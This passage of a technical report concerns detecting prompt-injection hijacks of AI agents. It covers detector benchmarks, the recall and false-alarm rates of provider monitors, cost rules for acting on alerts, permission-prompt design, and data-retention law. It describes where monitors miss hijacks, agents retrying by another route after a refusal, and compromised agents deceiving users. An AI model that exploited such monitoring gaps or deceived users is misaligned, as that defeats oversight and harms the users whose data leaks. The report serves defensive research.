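This happened mostly because of an oversight in training. The sequence model gives all unfamiliar tools the same code, but that code never appeared in the training data, and the untrained code made the model score innocent sessions as more likely to be attacks. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the code during training largely solved the problem. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and AUROC fell only to 0.794 with all names hidden.

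That remedy does not solve the threshold problem in general. Abbasi and colleagues also reimplemented DriftNet, whose code was not public, and tested it on types of agent absent from its training data. DriftNet's text encoder can represent any tool name, so new tools do not receive an untrained code. The detector still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC of at least 0.904, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% in the standard test to between 4.6% and 10.6% for medical, coding and web agents. For banking agents, the threshold was wrong in the other direction, and recall fell to 34.5%.

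A provider could reset the threshold for each new kind of agent without labels by choosing the value that flags the expected share of sessions. In a test with 200 unlabelled traces, this lowered the combined model's average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27% at a prevalence of 2%. Resetting the threshold can keep alerts within the alert budget, but it can't correct a detector that ranks the wrong sessions highest.

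Abbasi and colleagues tested the extreme case of entirely new toolsets by leaving out one of AgentDojo's four settings at a time. The behaviour model did not consistently outperform the combined model.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested data-flow rules on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has the advantage of using traces produced by real models. *AgentDojo* (2024) originally contained 629 security test cases. A program checks the result of each one, for example whether an email was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids needing another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

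Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs by five models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main test set had 2,294 hijacked traces and 392 benign ones. They applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift without changing them, and separately trained detectors of the same designs on other AgentDojo tasks.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
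| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet design | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors from AgentDrift performed no better than chance. The combined model flagged 22.4% of innocent traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish between them. The second column shows that a detector can tell hijacked traces in AgentDojo from innocent ones, at least when it is trained on other examples from the same benchmark.

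The experiment can't show what went wrong, because the benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, models and even what counts as a successful hijack. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and GPT-4o alone produced 81% of the hijacked traces. A provider's own traffic would probably differ from both benchmarks in just as many ways.

AlignmentCheck did transfer, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude without training on either benchmark. It also flagged fewer of the 4,987 traces in which an attack did not reach its goal. It flagged 6.3% of them with Claude and 21.2% with Llama, compared with 30.8% for the word model trained on AgentDojo. A judge that compares actions with the request may come closer to detecting a hijack rather than planted text, though the study was not designed to prove this. Meta had evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo,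 so the prompt may suit that benchmark unusually well.

Its alerts were less consistent than its rankings:

| Underlying model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

Claude produced both the best and the worst precision. The best figure is uncertain because it is based on only about 15 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.8% on 392 innocent traces. The 95% confidence interval for that precision runs from 0.203 to 0.591. AlignmentCheck counts a refusal to answer as a flag, and without Claude's refusals the false-positive rate would be 2.8%.

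All these tests used finished sessions, so recall is the share of hijacks found afterwards, when the data may already have left. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the detectors could decide before each call. They also ran AlignmentCheck without the input filter that normally accompanies it in LlamaFirewall, so its figures do not describe Meta's complete product.

### Synthetic text that gives away the answer

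The word model scored an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo, which suggests that it had learned to recognise how AgentDrift's data was made. A single model generated all of AgentDrift's traces, using separate instructions and one worked example for each category, and it tended to reuse details from the example. An address at the fictitious domain ext-audit.com appears in 28.9% of the injections, and 75.3% of the hard negatives mention $5,000.

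Some of the clues detectors use have nothing to do with attacks. The word "2026" was the strongest sign that a trace had not been hijacked. It occurred in 74.2% of ordinary training traces and 84.8% of those with a resisted injection, but in only 4.6% of hijacked ones. A detector can lower its error rate on such data by looking for the year, but this would be useless for real sessions.

Detectors could also use names to guess whether a trace was hijacked. Each trace belongs to an invented user with a company and a list of contacts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain meant all categories to share the same users, but because several generation jobs started at once, many created their own. As a result, a given user in the banking, web, coding or medical data usually appears in only one category. To measure the effect, the researchers used a lookup table that ignores what the agent did and predicts the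 usual category for that user. It correctly classified 86.1% of test traces as hijacked or not, but only 47.7% in the email data, where all categories did share the same users.

This does not mean that DriftNet relied on names. Abbasi and colleagues found that hiding them barely changed the word model's results, because so many other words revealed the category. DriftNet also found the exact step where an injection entered, which a lookup table could not do. But its text encoder receives the same repeated phrases as the word model, so its F1 of 0.983 can't show how much it learned about hijacking. The rebuilt version got an F1 of 0.973 on the same split of AgentDrift but did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Pinjari and Saint-Germain state that their results establish nothing about real agent traffic.

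AgentDojo has a similar weakness despite its real traces. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked traces and in none of the innocent ones, so a simple search for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The search would also flag 94.7% of the attacks that failed, so it detects the benchmark's injections but is little help in determining whether the agent obeyed them.

Detectors that look only for planted text also struggle outside familiar tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several released detectors on the kind of tool output an agent actually receives. At their default settings, they raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless outputs. When their thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate, they missed almost every injection. But one of them, PIGuard, caught nearly all injections at that same rate on BIPIA, an older benchmark that developers often use to compare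 such detectors. Features that an attacker can influence are also unreliable, even if a detector that uses them scores well on a fixed benchmark.

### The same detectors at 1 in 100,000

A prevalence of 2% is 2,000 times the rate in the example, where 100 of 10 million daily sessions are hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues had too few traces to test a rate that low, but recall and the false-positive rate are enough to calculate precision at that rate. The table uses the combined model's results on AgentDrift, and AlignmentCheck's best result, which came from using Claude on AgentDojo.

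| | Combined model | AlignmentCheck with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 77 | 88 |
| False alerts a day | 1.92 million | 380,000 |
| Precision | 0.004% | 0.023% |
| Flagged sessions for each real hijack | About 25,000 | About 4,300 |

An alert from the combined model raises the estimated probability of a hijack by a factor of only about 4, compared with about 23 for AlignmentCheck and about 800 for the hypothetical detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even DriftNet's published rates would produce 98 true alerts and about 148,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.07%.

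The word model raised no false alarms on 825 innocent traces, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 40,000 false alerts a day. This limit comes from the rule that when a test of n innocent sessions produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about 8 in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 375,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm, and AgentDojo supplied only 392.

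Almost all of a provider's sessions are benign, so the share of live sessions that a detector flags is very nearly its false-positive rate. This gives the provider an advantage over researchers, because the provider can measure that share in a day, without labels and before anyone acts on the alerts. Recall is much harder to measure because it still requires red-team attacks or hijacks that someone discovered independently.

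### Monitors that providers already run

Two companies have published false-alarm rates from ordinary use of their own agents. OpenAI's figures are for Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a separate model that monitored the screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible prompt injection. On 77 injection attempts from red-team sessions, this monitor had a recall of 99% and a precision of 90%. It missed one borderline case, which Operator itself had resisted. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it raised 46 false alarms, a rate of 0.34%.

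The 90% precision depends on how many harmless screens were in the first test, which the card does not state. Finding 76 attempts at that precision implies only about eight false alarms. With the 46 false alarms from the normal screens instead, precision would be 62%, and it would be lower still in real use, where injections are far rarer. The recall is also uncertain, because one miss in 77 is compatible with a true recall as low as 93%.

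If a session has 20 screens and the errors are independent, the monitor would pause about 6.5% of innocent sessions. For a provider with 10 million sessions a day, that would be about 650,000 pauses. The real number could be lower if the same few websites cause most of the false alarms. Because the monitor detects planted text, some of its correct pauses would interrupt agents that would have ignored the injection.

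OpenAI nevertheless relied heavily on the monitor. When it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, the model's own susceptibility in a set of injection tests fell only from 23% to 20%, and OpenAI (2025) described the unchanged monitor as the primary layer of defence. A separate monitor can also improve faster than the agent's model. After one red-team session uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, presumably measured on those attacks.

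Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, is closer to AlignmentCheck. The agent's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission. In this mode, one detector scans tool results for injections, and a second, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges each action before it runs. According to the website samsen-knowledge, the second detector reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, which might lead it to approve an unjustified action. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

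Anthropic's results, as gu-log (2026) reports them, show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 tool calls from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses on exfiltration. The remaining false alarm rate of 0.4% per call is still high for a large provider, because it would affect 7.7% of innocent sessions if each had 20 calls and errors were independent. But unlike the scores from finished traces, these figures describe a monitor that can stop an action before data leaves.

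Willison reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the risk of injection and exfiltration was far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer.

An outside test of whether auto mode stops Claude Code from exceeding the user's permission had much less favourable results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the benchmark, which came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. The researchers gave Claude Code routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, with instructions that varied in how clearly they set the limits of its permission. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded those limits, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the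 111 that did not. None of these sessions was hijacked, but if an attacker changes only one detail of the user's task, like the address for the supplier's contract, the monitor may face a decision closer to these than to the obvious thefts in Anthropic's synthetic test.

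## Deciding what to do with an alert

Claude Code's monitor blocks actions it flags as suspicious. A provider can also respond more mildly, for example by keeping a fuller record or asking the user a question. A detector that is far too imprecise to justify blocking may be good enough for these milder responses.

### When an alert is worth acting on

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derived a rule for banks that works for agents too. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is a hijack, L the loss that a response would prevent, and C the cost of the response. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss of pL. Responding costs C, whether or not the alert is real. The provider should therefore act when:

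pL > C, or equivalently p > C / L

In one example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, so letting it through costs €100 on average. If checking the payment costs €10, the bank should check it, even though it is probably genuine.

The detector in the 10-million-session example has a precision of 0.8%. If a hijack causes a $1,000 loss, acting on an alert prevents at most about $8 in losses on average. Asking the user to confirm the action costs 50 cents if it takes half a minute and the user is paid $60 an hour, so it is worthwhile, but a $25 review is not. Reviewing all 10,080 daily alerts would cost $252,000 to prevent at most $80,000 in losses, whereas confirmations would cost about $5,000. A review would be worthwhile if precision rose above 2.5% or the loss per hijack rose above about $3,150.

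C has to include the harm of interrupting innocent users. If c is the direct cost of the response and h the average harm to an innocent user, then:

C = c + (1 − p)h

Suppose suspending a session costs the provider nothing but makes one in 20 innocent users miss a deadline worth $200. C is then about $10, so suspending the session is no longer worthwhile for an $8 alert.

Höppner and colleagues point out that p must be a true probability, not just a score that ranks cases. Suppose a developer trains a detector on data in which half the sessions are attacks, and the detector gives a session a score of 0.9. If that score is accurate for the training data, the evidence multiplies the odds of a hijack by 9. When only 1 in 100,000 sessions is hijacked, p is about 9 in 100,000, and the alert is worth 9 cents instead of $900.

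L is harder to estimate for data than for money. Some of the fraud studies that Wickramanayake and colleagues surveyed set L to a card's remaining credit instead of the payment amount, since a thief who succeeds once can spend the rest. An agent provider could base L on everything the agent can still reach. A small test request to an attacker's server would then justify a response even if it carried no private data.

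A provider that counts only its own losses will set L too low if its customers bear most of the harm. EU law gives banks less room to ignore their customers' losses. In a ruling announced in October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent (*Payment services*, 2026). The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer.

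Even rough cost estimates can change which detector looks best. In *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*, Showalter and Wu (2019) compared fraud-detection models on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and found no correlation between a model's F1 score and the money it saved.

### A ladder of responses

A provider with several possible responses should choose the one with the largest pL − C. The amounts in this table are invented. The last column shows, compared with the row above, the extra cost of each response divided by the extra loss it prevents.

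| Response | Cost per alert | Loss prevented per hijack | Better than the row above when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full trace for longer | $0.0001 | $10 | 0.001% (compared with doing nothing) |
| Hold the outbound action for a slower automatic check | $0.02 | $500 | 0.004% |
| Hold the action and ask the user | $0.50 | $700 | 0.24% |
| Suspend the whole session | $10 | $900 | 4.75% |
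| Suspend the session and have a person review it | $35 | $950 | 50% |

At a precision of 0.8%, asking the user is the best choice. Human review is justified only when an alert is much more likely to be correct, because suspending the session has already prevented most of the loss.

Reviewing an alert can be worth more than the table suggests, because it may protect other customers. If confirming one hijack let the provider stop a campaign of 25 hijacks, and stopping each was worth $1,000, reviewing an alert with a 0.8% chance of being real would be worth about $200. This applies only to the first alert from a campaign, so reviewers should prioritize alerts with an unfamiliar source or destination.

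### Declines and step-up checks

Card issuers grade their responses in a similar way. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the check during payment favours precision over recall, because a false alarm blocks a genuine purchase. Investigators handle less certain cases later. The step-up check falls between these two responses and is an extra confirmation that the bank demands only when a payment looks risky.

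In the EU, the usual check is strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. A bank may skip it for an online payment that its monitoring rates as low-risk, as *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK's version of the EU rule, explains. But the bank's own fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives these rates:

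| Largest payment exempt | Reference rate for cards | Reference rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over 90 days, including fraud whose proceeds the bank recovered. A bank whose rate exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for payments of that size until its rate has been low enough for one quarter. The payment limits fit the cost rule fairly well. At the reference rates for cards, the average loss is 13 cents on a payment at the €100 limit, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500.

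A provider could adopt a similar rule and let agents send small amounts of data without confirmation as long as few of these actions turned out to be hijacks. But if customers never noticed leaks, the provider's recorded hijack rate would be low however many it missed, so it would have to base the exemption on red-team tests or random checks.

Strong authentication appears to reduce fraud. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. Authentication may not explain the whole difference, because these payments may be riskier for other reasons. The EBA also found that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from the requirement. Similarly, attackers who learn which agent actions need no confirmation will probably use those.

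The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Its member governments adopted the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) dates the final vote to 14 December. The compromise text keeps strong authentication and gives more detail on the low-risk exemption, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). Most of the new technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force (PwC Legal, 2026). The current reference rates will therefore probably remain until 2028.

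Under another of the new duties, a bank will have to refuse a transfer when the payee's name does not match the account number (DLA Piper, 2026). This check is a better model for agents than an identity check, which a hijacked session would pass. In the case of the misdirected contract, the provider could compare the address in the supplier's latest email with the one in the customer's supplier list, and hold the outgoing message if they differ.

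Researchers mostly assume the cost of a wrongly declined payment instead of measuring it. Höppner and colleagues use a fixed cost for investigating the payment and contacting the cardholder, but note that a bank could add a variable cost for the cardholder's inconvenience. Wedge and colleagues also assume their figure of about €1. Neither figure includes the loss from customers who stop using the card, so a provider should be cautious about using them to estimate the cost of blocking an innocent agent.

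### Users who approve by habit

Asking the user prevents a loss only if the user refuses the harmful requests. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the Anthropic announcement that Willison discussed. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. The software vendor Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automatic monitor blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results come from a company that was promoting the monitor as a replacement for prompts, but independent studies also find that many users barely read prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users, of whom only three read prompts carefully and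 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

Under the cost rule, whether an alert should prompt users depends on how often they catch hijacks. If they catch 17%, using an $8 alert to prompt them is worth about $1.35, which justifies a 50-cent prompt. If they catch 5%, it is worth 40 cents, which is less than the prompt costs.

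A well-targeted step-up check would interrupt people far less often than ordinary permission prompts. With 10,080 alerts a day across 1 million accounts, each account would get one about every 99 days on average. But if 1,000 accounts produced nearly all the false alerts, their users would see about ten a day and soon stop reading them. Users who also see ordinary permission prompts may not notice that the step-up check is different.

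*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompting users according to risk was the only method that promised both few interruptions and high security, but that no product did this as of May. Claude Code's auto mode comes close. Users may be reluctant to rely on such a system. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants would let a model decide when to ask them, but only for low-stakes tasks. Anthropic's monitor, however, caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

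### What a prompt should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of a permission prompt affects people's decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

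The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four types of prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
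| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points in unsafe approvals to an increase of 4. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where the two fuller prompts each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

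If a provider's users did as well with the fourth prompt, they would catch 76% of hijacks, and an $8 alert would be worth about $6. They would also refuse 14% of harmless requests. If each wrong refusal cost $5, this would add about 70 cents to the cost of each alert, and the prompt would still be worthwhile. Real users would probably do worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas at a precision of 0.8% only about one prompt in 126 would concern a hijack.

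For the hijacked email summary, a prompt based on this design might read:

> You asked for a summary of today's email. The agent is trying to open a link from message 9, which was sent by someone outside your company. The link contains a name and home address from a personnel email. Do you want to allow this?

The provider should write the prompt from its own records, not from the agent's explanation. In an experiment with 303 people, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them (Li, Dai and colleagues, *Are You Sure?*, 2026). The provider could also mention in the prompt that nobody can take the data back once it is sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action is reversible and requiring stronger confirmation when it is not.

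### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run overnight or in automatic jobs, like the one that read GitHub issues for Cline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that an agent should pause if the user does not respond. Pausing is the safer default, but it raises C because a job paused at midnight may wait until morning. The provider can reduce the delay by holding only the suspicious message and letting the agent finish the rest of the task. A customer could also name a colleague or security team to answer when the user is away.

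Blocking an action automatically may be the only way to respond in time. Hossain and colleagues' software tracked which data each file came from and detected 89.2% of 120 policy violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The software also blocked actions when its records were incomplete, which could stop many innocent sessions at a provider that can't fully observe the tools its agents use.

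Blocking a single call may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. An agent that can't open the attacker's web page might try to email the same data instead, so the provider should apply the block to the data and the destination for the rest of the session.

### The reviewers' workload

Human reviewers have more time and training than users, but they are expensive. If a review takes 20 minutes, one analyst can handle 24 alerts in an eight-hour day. The provider would need 420 analysts for its 10,080 daily alerts, and each analyst would see a real hijack about once every five working days. By comparison, Google's insider-threat team planned for ten audits a day.

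It is uncertain how well analysts would work under these conditions. Axelsson's view that staff lose faith in a detector once half its alerts are false came from studies of industrial operators, and the fatigue figures for Claude Code come from people approving an agent's commands. Security analysts may stay attentive longer because reviewing alerts is their job, but a week of almost all false alarms would probably affect them too.

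A provider could measure this by adding known red-team sessions to the queue and recording how many each analyst recognises at the start and end of a shift. Analysts would also see realistic attacks more often, which might help them stay alert. If one alert in 20 were a test, analysts would have about 5% more alerts to review. Combining alerts that share a source would reduce their workload.

### Before or after the data leaves

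A bank that finds fraud late can often still make up the victim's loss with a refund, even without recovering the money from the thief. No provider can do the equivalent for a leaked medical record. Banks don't always refund victims, though. The EBA reports that users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because fraudsters had tricked them into making the transfers. According to The Portugal Brief, the new EU rules would give banks 15 business days to refund victims of fraudsters who pose as the bank, subject to conditions.

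L therefore falls sharply once an agent has sent the data. A check before the action could prevent the whole $1,000 loss, while an alert an hour later might prevent only part of it. This favours a less accurate check before the action over a more accurate one afterwards, as long as the early check doesn't interrupt too many innocent sessions. For this reason, OpenAI's Operator paused before continuing.

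A detector that waits for the end of the session has more evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fraud model performed better when it could also use the payments that followed a suspicious one. For example, a first payment in a foreign country looks suspicious, but further payments in the same area suggest that the cardholder is travelling. Likewise, if an agent opens an unfamiliar site and then cites it in the report the user requested, the visit was probably innocent, but a hijack becomes more likely if the agent retries the address with a longer encoded string.

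Late detection is most useful for passwords and keys, because the owner can cancel them before a thief uses them. Suppose that replacing a leaked key within an hour prevents $600 of the loss and costs $20 in interrupted work. Replacing the key is then worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real exceeds 3.3%. A single alert, at 0.8%, would not justify it, but a group of alerts traced to one planted page would.

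The opportunity can last for weeks, as it did in Cline's case. Cline deleted the wrong token, so a provider that recommends replacing a key should also ask the customer to test that the old one no longer works. The provider should cancel only the keys that the agent may have leaked, so that a false alarm interrupts as little work as possible.

### Whom to tell

If an alert comes before the agent acts, the provider should normally ask the user, who knows what the task was. After a suspected leak from a company account, the provider should also tell the company's security team, which can cancel keys and search other mailboxes for the same planted email. Private users have no such team, so the notice they receive has to explain in plain language what to do next.

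If the evidence suggests that the user directed the theft, the provider should contact the company's security team rather than the user, since a notice to the user could warn the thief. In a hijacking, the notice should make clear that the user is the victim, so that the company doesn't suspend them.

Notices sent after the fact need higher precision than prompts do. A provider that sent a notice for every alert would wrongly tell about 10,000 people a day that their data might have leaked, and many would learn to ignore later notices. It should send one only after a review or a match with a known attack has raised the probability that the alert is correct.

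A useful notice would include:

- the user's request, in the original words;
- the time and exact destination of the suspicious action, and whether the provider stopped it;
- the item that contained the planted text, so that the customer can find and remove other copies;
- the data that the agent sent, and any passwords or keys that it read and might also have sent;
- the steps the provider has taken, and the facts it could not establish.

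The notice should identify passwords and keys by name instead of repeating them, because email is not a safe place for secrets. It should also leave out the planted instructions or make them harmless, for example by including them only as an image. The customer may have its own agent that reads security notices, and that agent could follow the instructions.

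## What privacy rules and contracts let a provider collect

A provider can name the planted email and the leaked data in a notice only if it still has those parts of the trace. Under many business contracts it would have neither, usually because of zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. Contracts and privacy law therefore determine which detection methods a provider can use.

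### What the companies keep

The terms vary by company, model and contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversations by default but requires 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts that its software flags when its ordinary models are used, but it logs everything for other companies' advanced models.

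Microsoft's terms depend on whose model the customer runs. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for AI models, Anthropic processes the data and customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. For OpenAI's models on Azure, data could be stored for up to 30 days for abuse review, and approved customers could opt out of both storage and human review, according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation.

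| Service | Content kept | Automated scanning | Human review | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Yes | Possible by default, excluded under ZDR | For approved customers, on some services |
| Fable and Mythos on Anthropic's API | 30 days | Yes | By a few approved staff, for example after a flag | Only with special safeguards or Anthropic's express permission |
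| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Yes | Flagged prompts, but not for customers with a master agreement | Yes, if the customer also turns off features that store data |
| Other companies' advanced models on Google Cloud | Everything, up to 30 days | Yes, by Google and the model's maker | Flagged prompts | Sometimes, with the maker's approval |
| Fable and Mythos in Microsoft Foundry | 30 days | Yes, by Anthropic | As on Anthropic's API | As on Anthropic's API |

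Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR, and it keeps the classification scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report. It can also withdraw a customer's ZDR for a particular model after giving notice.

### The dispute over 30 days

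Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026. The company argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

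In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed that checking each interaction separately is not enough, but proposed another solution, Private Safety Processing. Convective, a consultancy, describes how it works in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, based on its reading of the implementation guide. When a classifier flags an interaction or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. Its staff can see an alert's category and severity, but only the customer can see the content.

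Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can hold the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Both schemes still store content somewhere. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some data. Gogia adds that ZDR leaves the customer to investigate. A bank with a security team can do that, but a ten-person firm may not be able to.

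Individual users cannot choose ZDR, which never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes. Providers may therefore have fuller records for individuals than for the companies whose mailboxes are most valuable to attackers.

### Hosted agents and permitted purposes

Agents that run on a provider's servers leave more data there, because a long task needs somewhere to store its progress. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention (ZDR) on its agents endpoint, where the stored data remains until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its hosted Managed Agents until they are deleted, and won't run those agents for customers who use the ZDR version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Google stores Deep Research sessions for seven days, and customers can't turn this off, according to Google Cloud's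 *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A company that requires ZDR may therefore have to run its agents itself, which hides their network connections from the provider.

A provider may hold a record without being allowed to search it for hijacks. For its ordinary models, Google may log flagged prompts only to check whether the customer broke its rules, and the victim of a hijack hasn't broken any. Anthropic's new safeguards screen for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, which is closer to detecting hijacks. OpenAI mentions agents that stop following the user's intent. A provider that wants to search for hijacked sessions should state that purpose in its contracts, especially since EU law limits the use of personal data to stated purposes.

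### Which detectors each arrangement rules out

ZDR leaves a provider able to check a session while it runs. The agent's software normally sends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider can compare an action with the user's request, apply data-flow rules and look for decoys before it deletes anything. Methods that need a memory of other sessions suffer most:

| Method | Content kept for 30 days | Plain ZDR | Content in the customer's storage |
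|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an action against the request | Yes | Yes, during the session | Yes |
| Compare a destination with the account's history | Yes | No, because the destination is content | Yes, if the history is complete |
| Link sessions from different customers | Yes, if contracts permit | No | Only if some identifier leaves each customer's storage |
| Search old traces for a newly discovered page | For the past 30 days | No | For saved interactions from the past 30 days |
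| Have the provider's reviewers read a trace | Yes, under access limits | No | No, but the customer's staff can |

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise checks across accounts, but these may cover only the accounts of a single customer. Tracing a campaign to its source requires finding links between unrelated customers.

Even 30 days of old traces is a short period to search, because many injected pages stay online for a year or more. If such a page hijacked one session a day for a year, a search of the past 30 days would find 30 of the 365 hijacked sessions. If the provider had saved only a random 1% of interactions, and its classifier had missed all 30, the search would have a 26% chance of finding at least one.

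### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything in a mailbox. A company needs a legal basis to use such information. The provider can't realistically get consent from everyone who has written to its user, so its most likely basis is legitimate interest. To rely on this basis, the provider must name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

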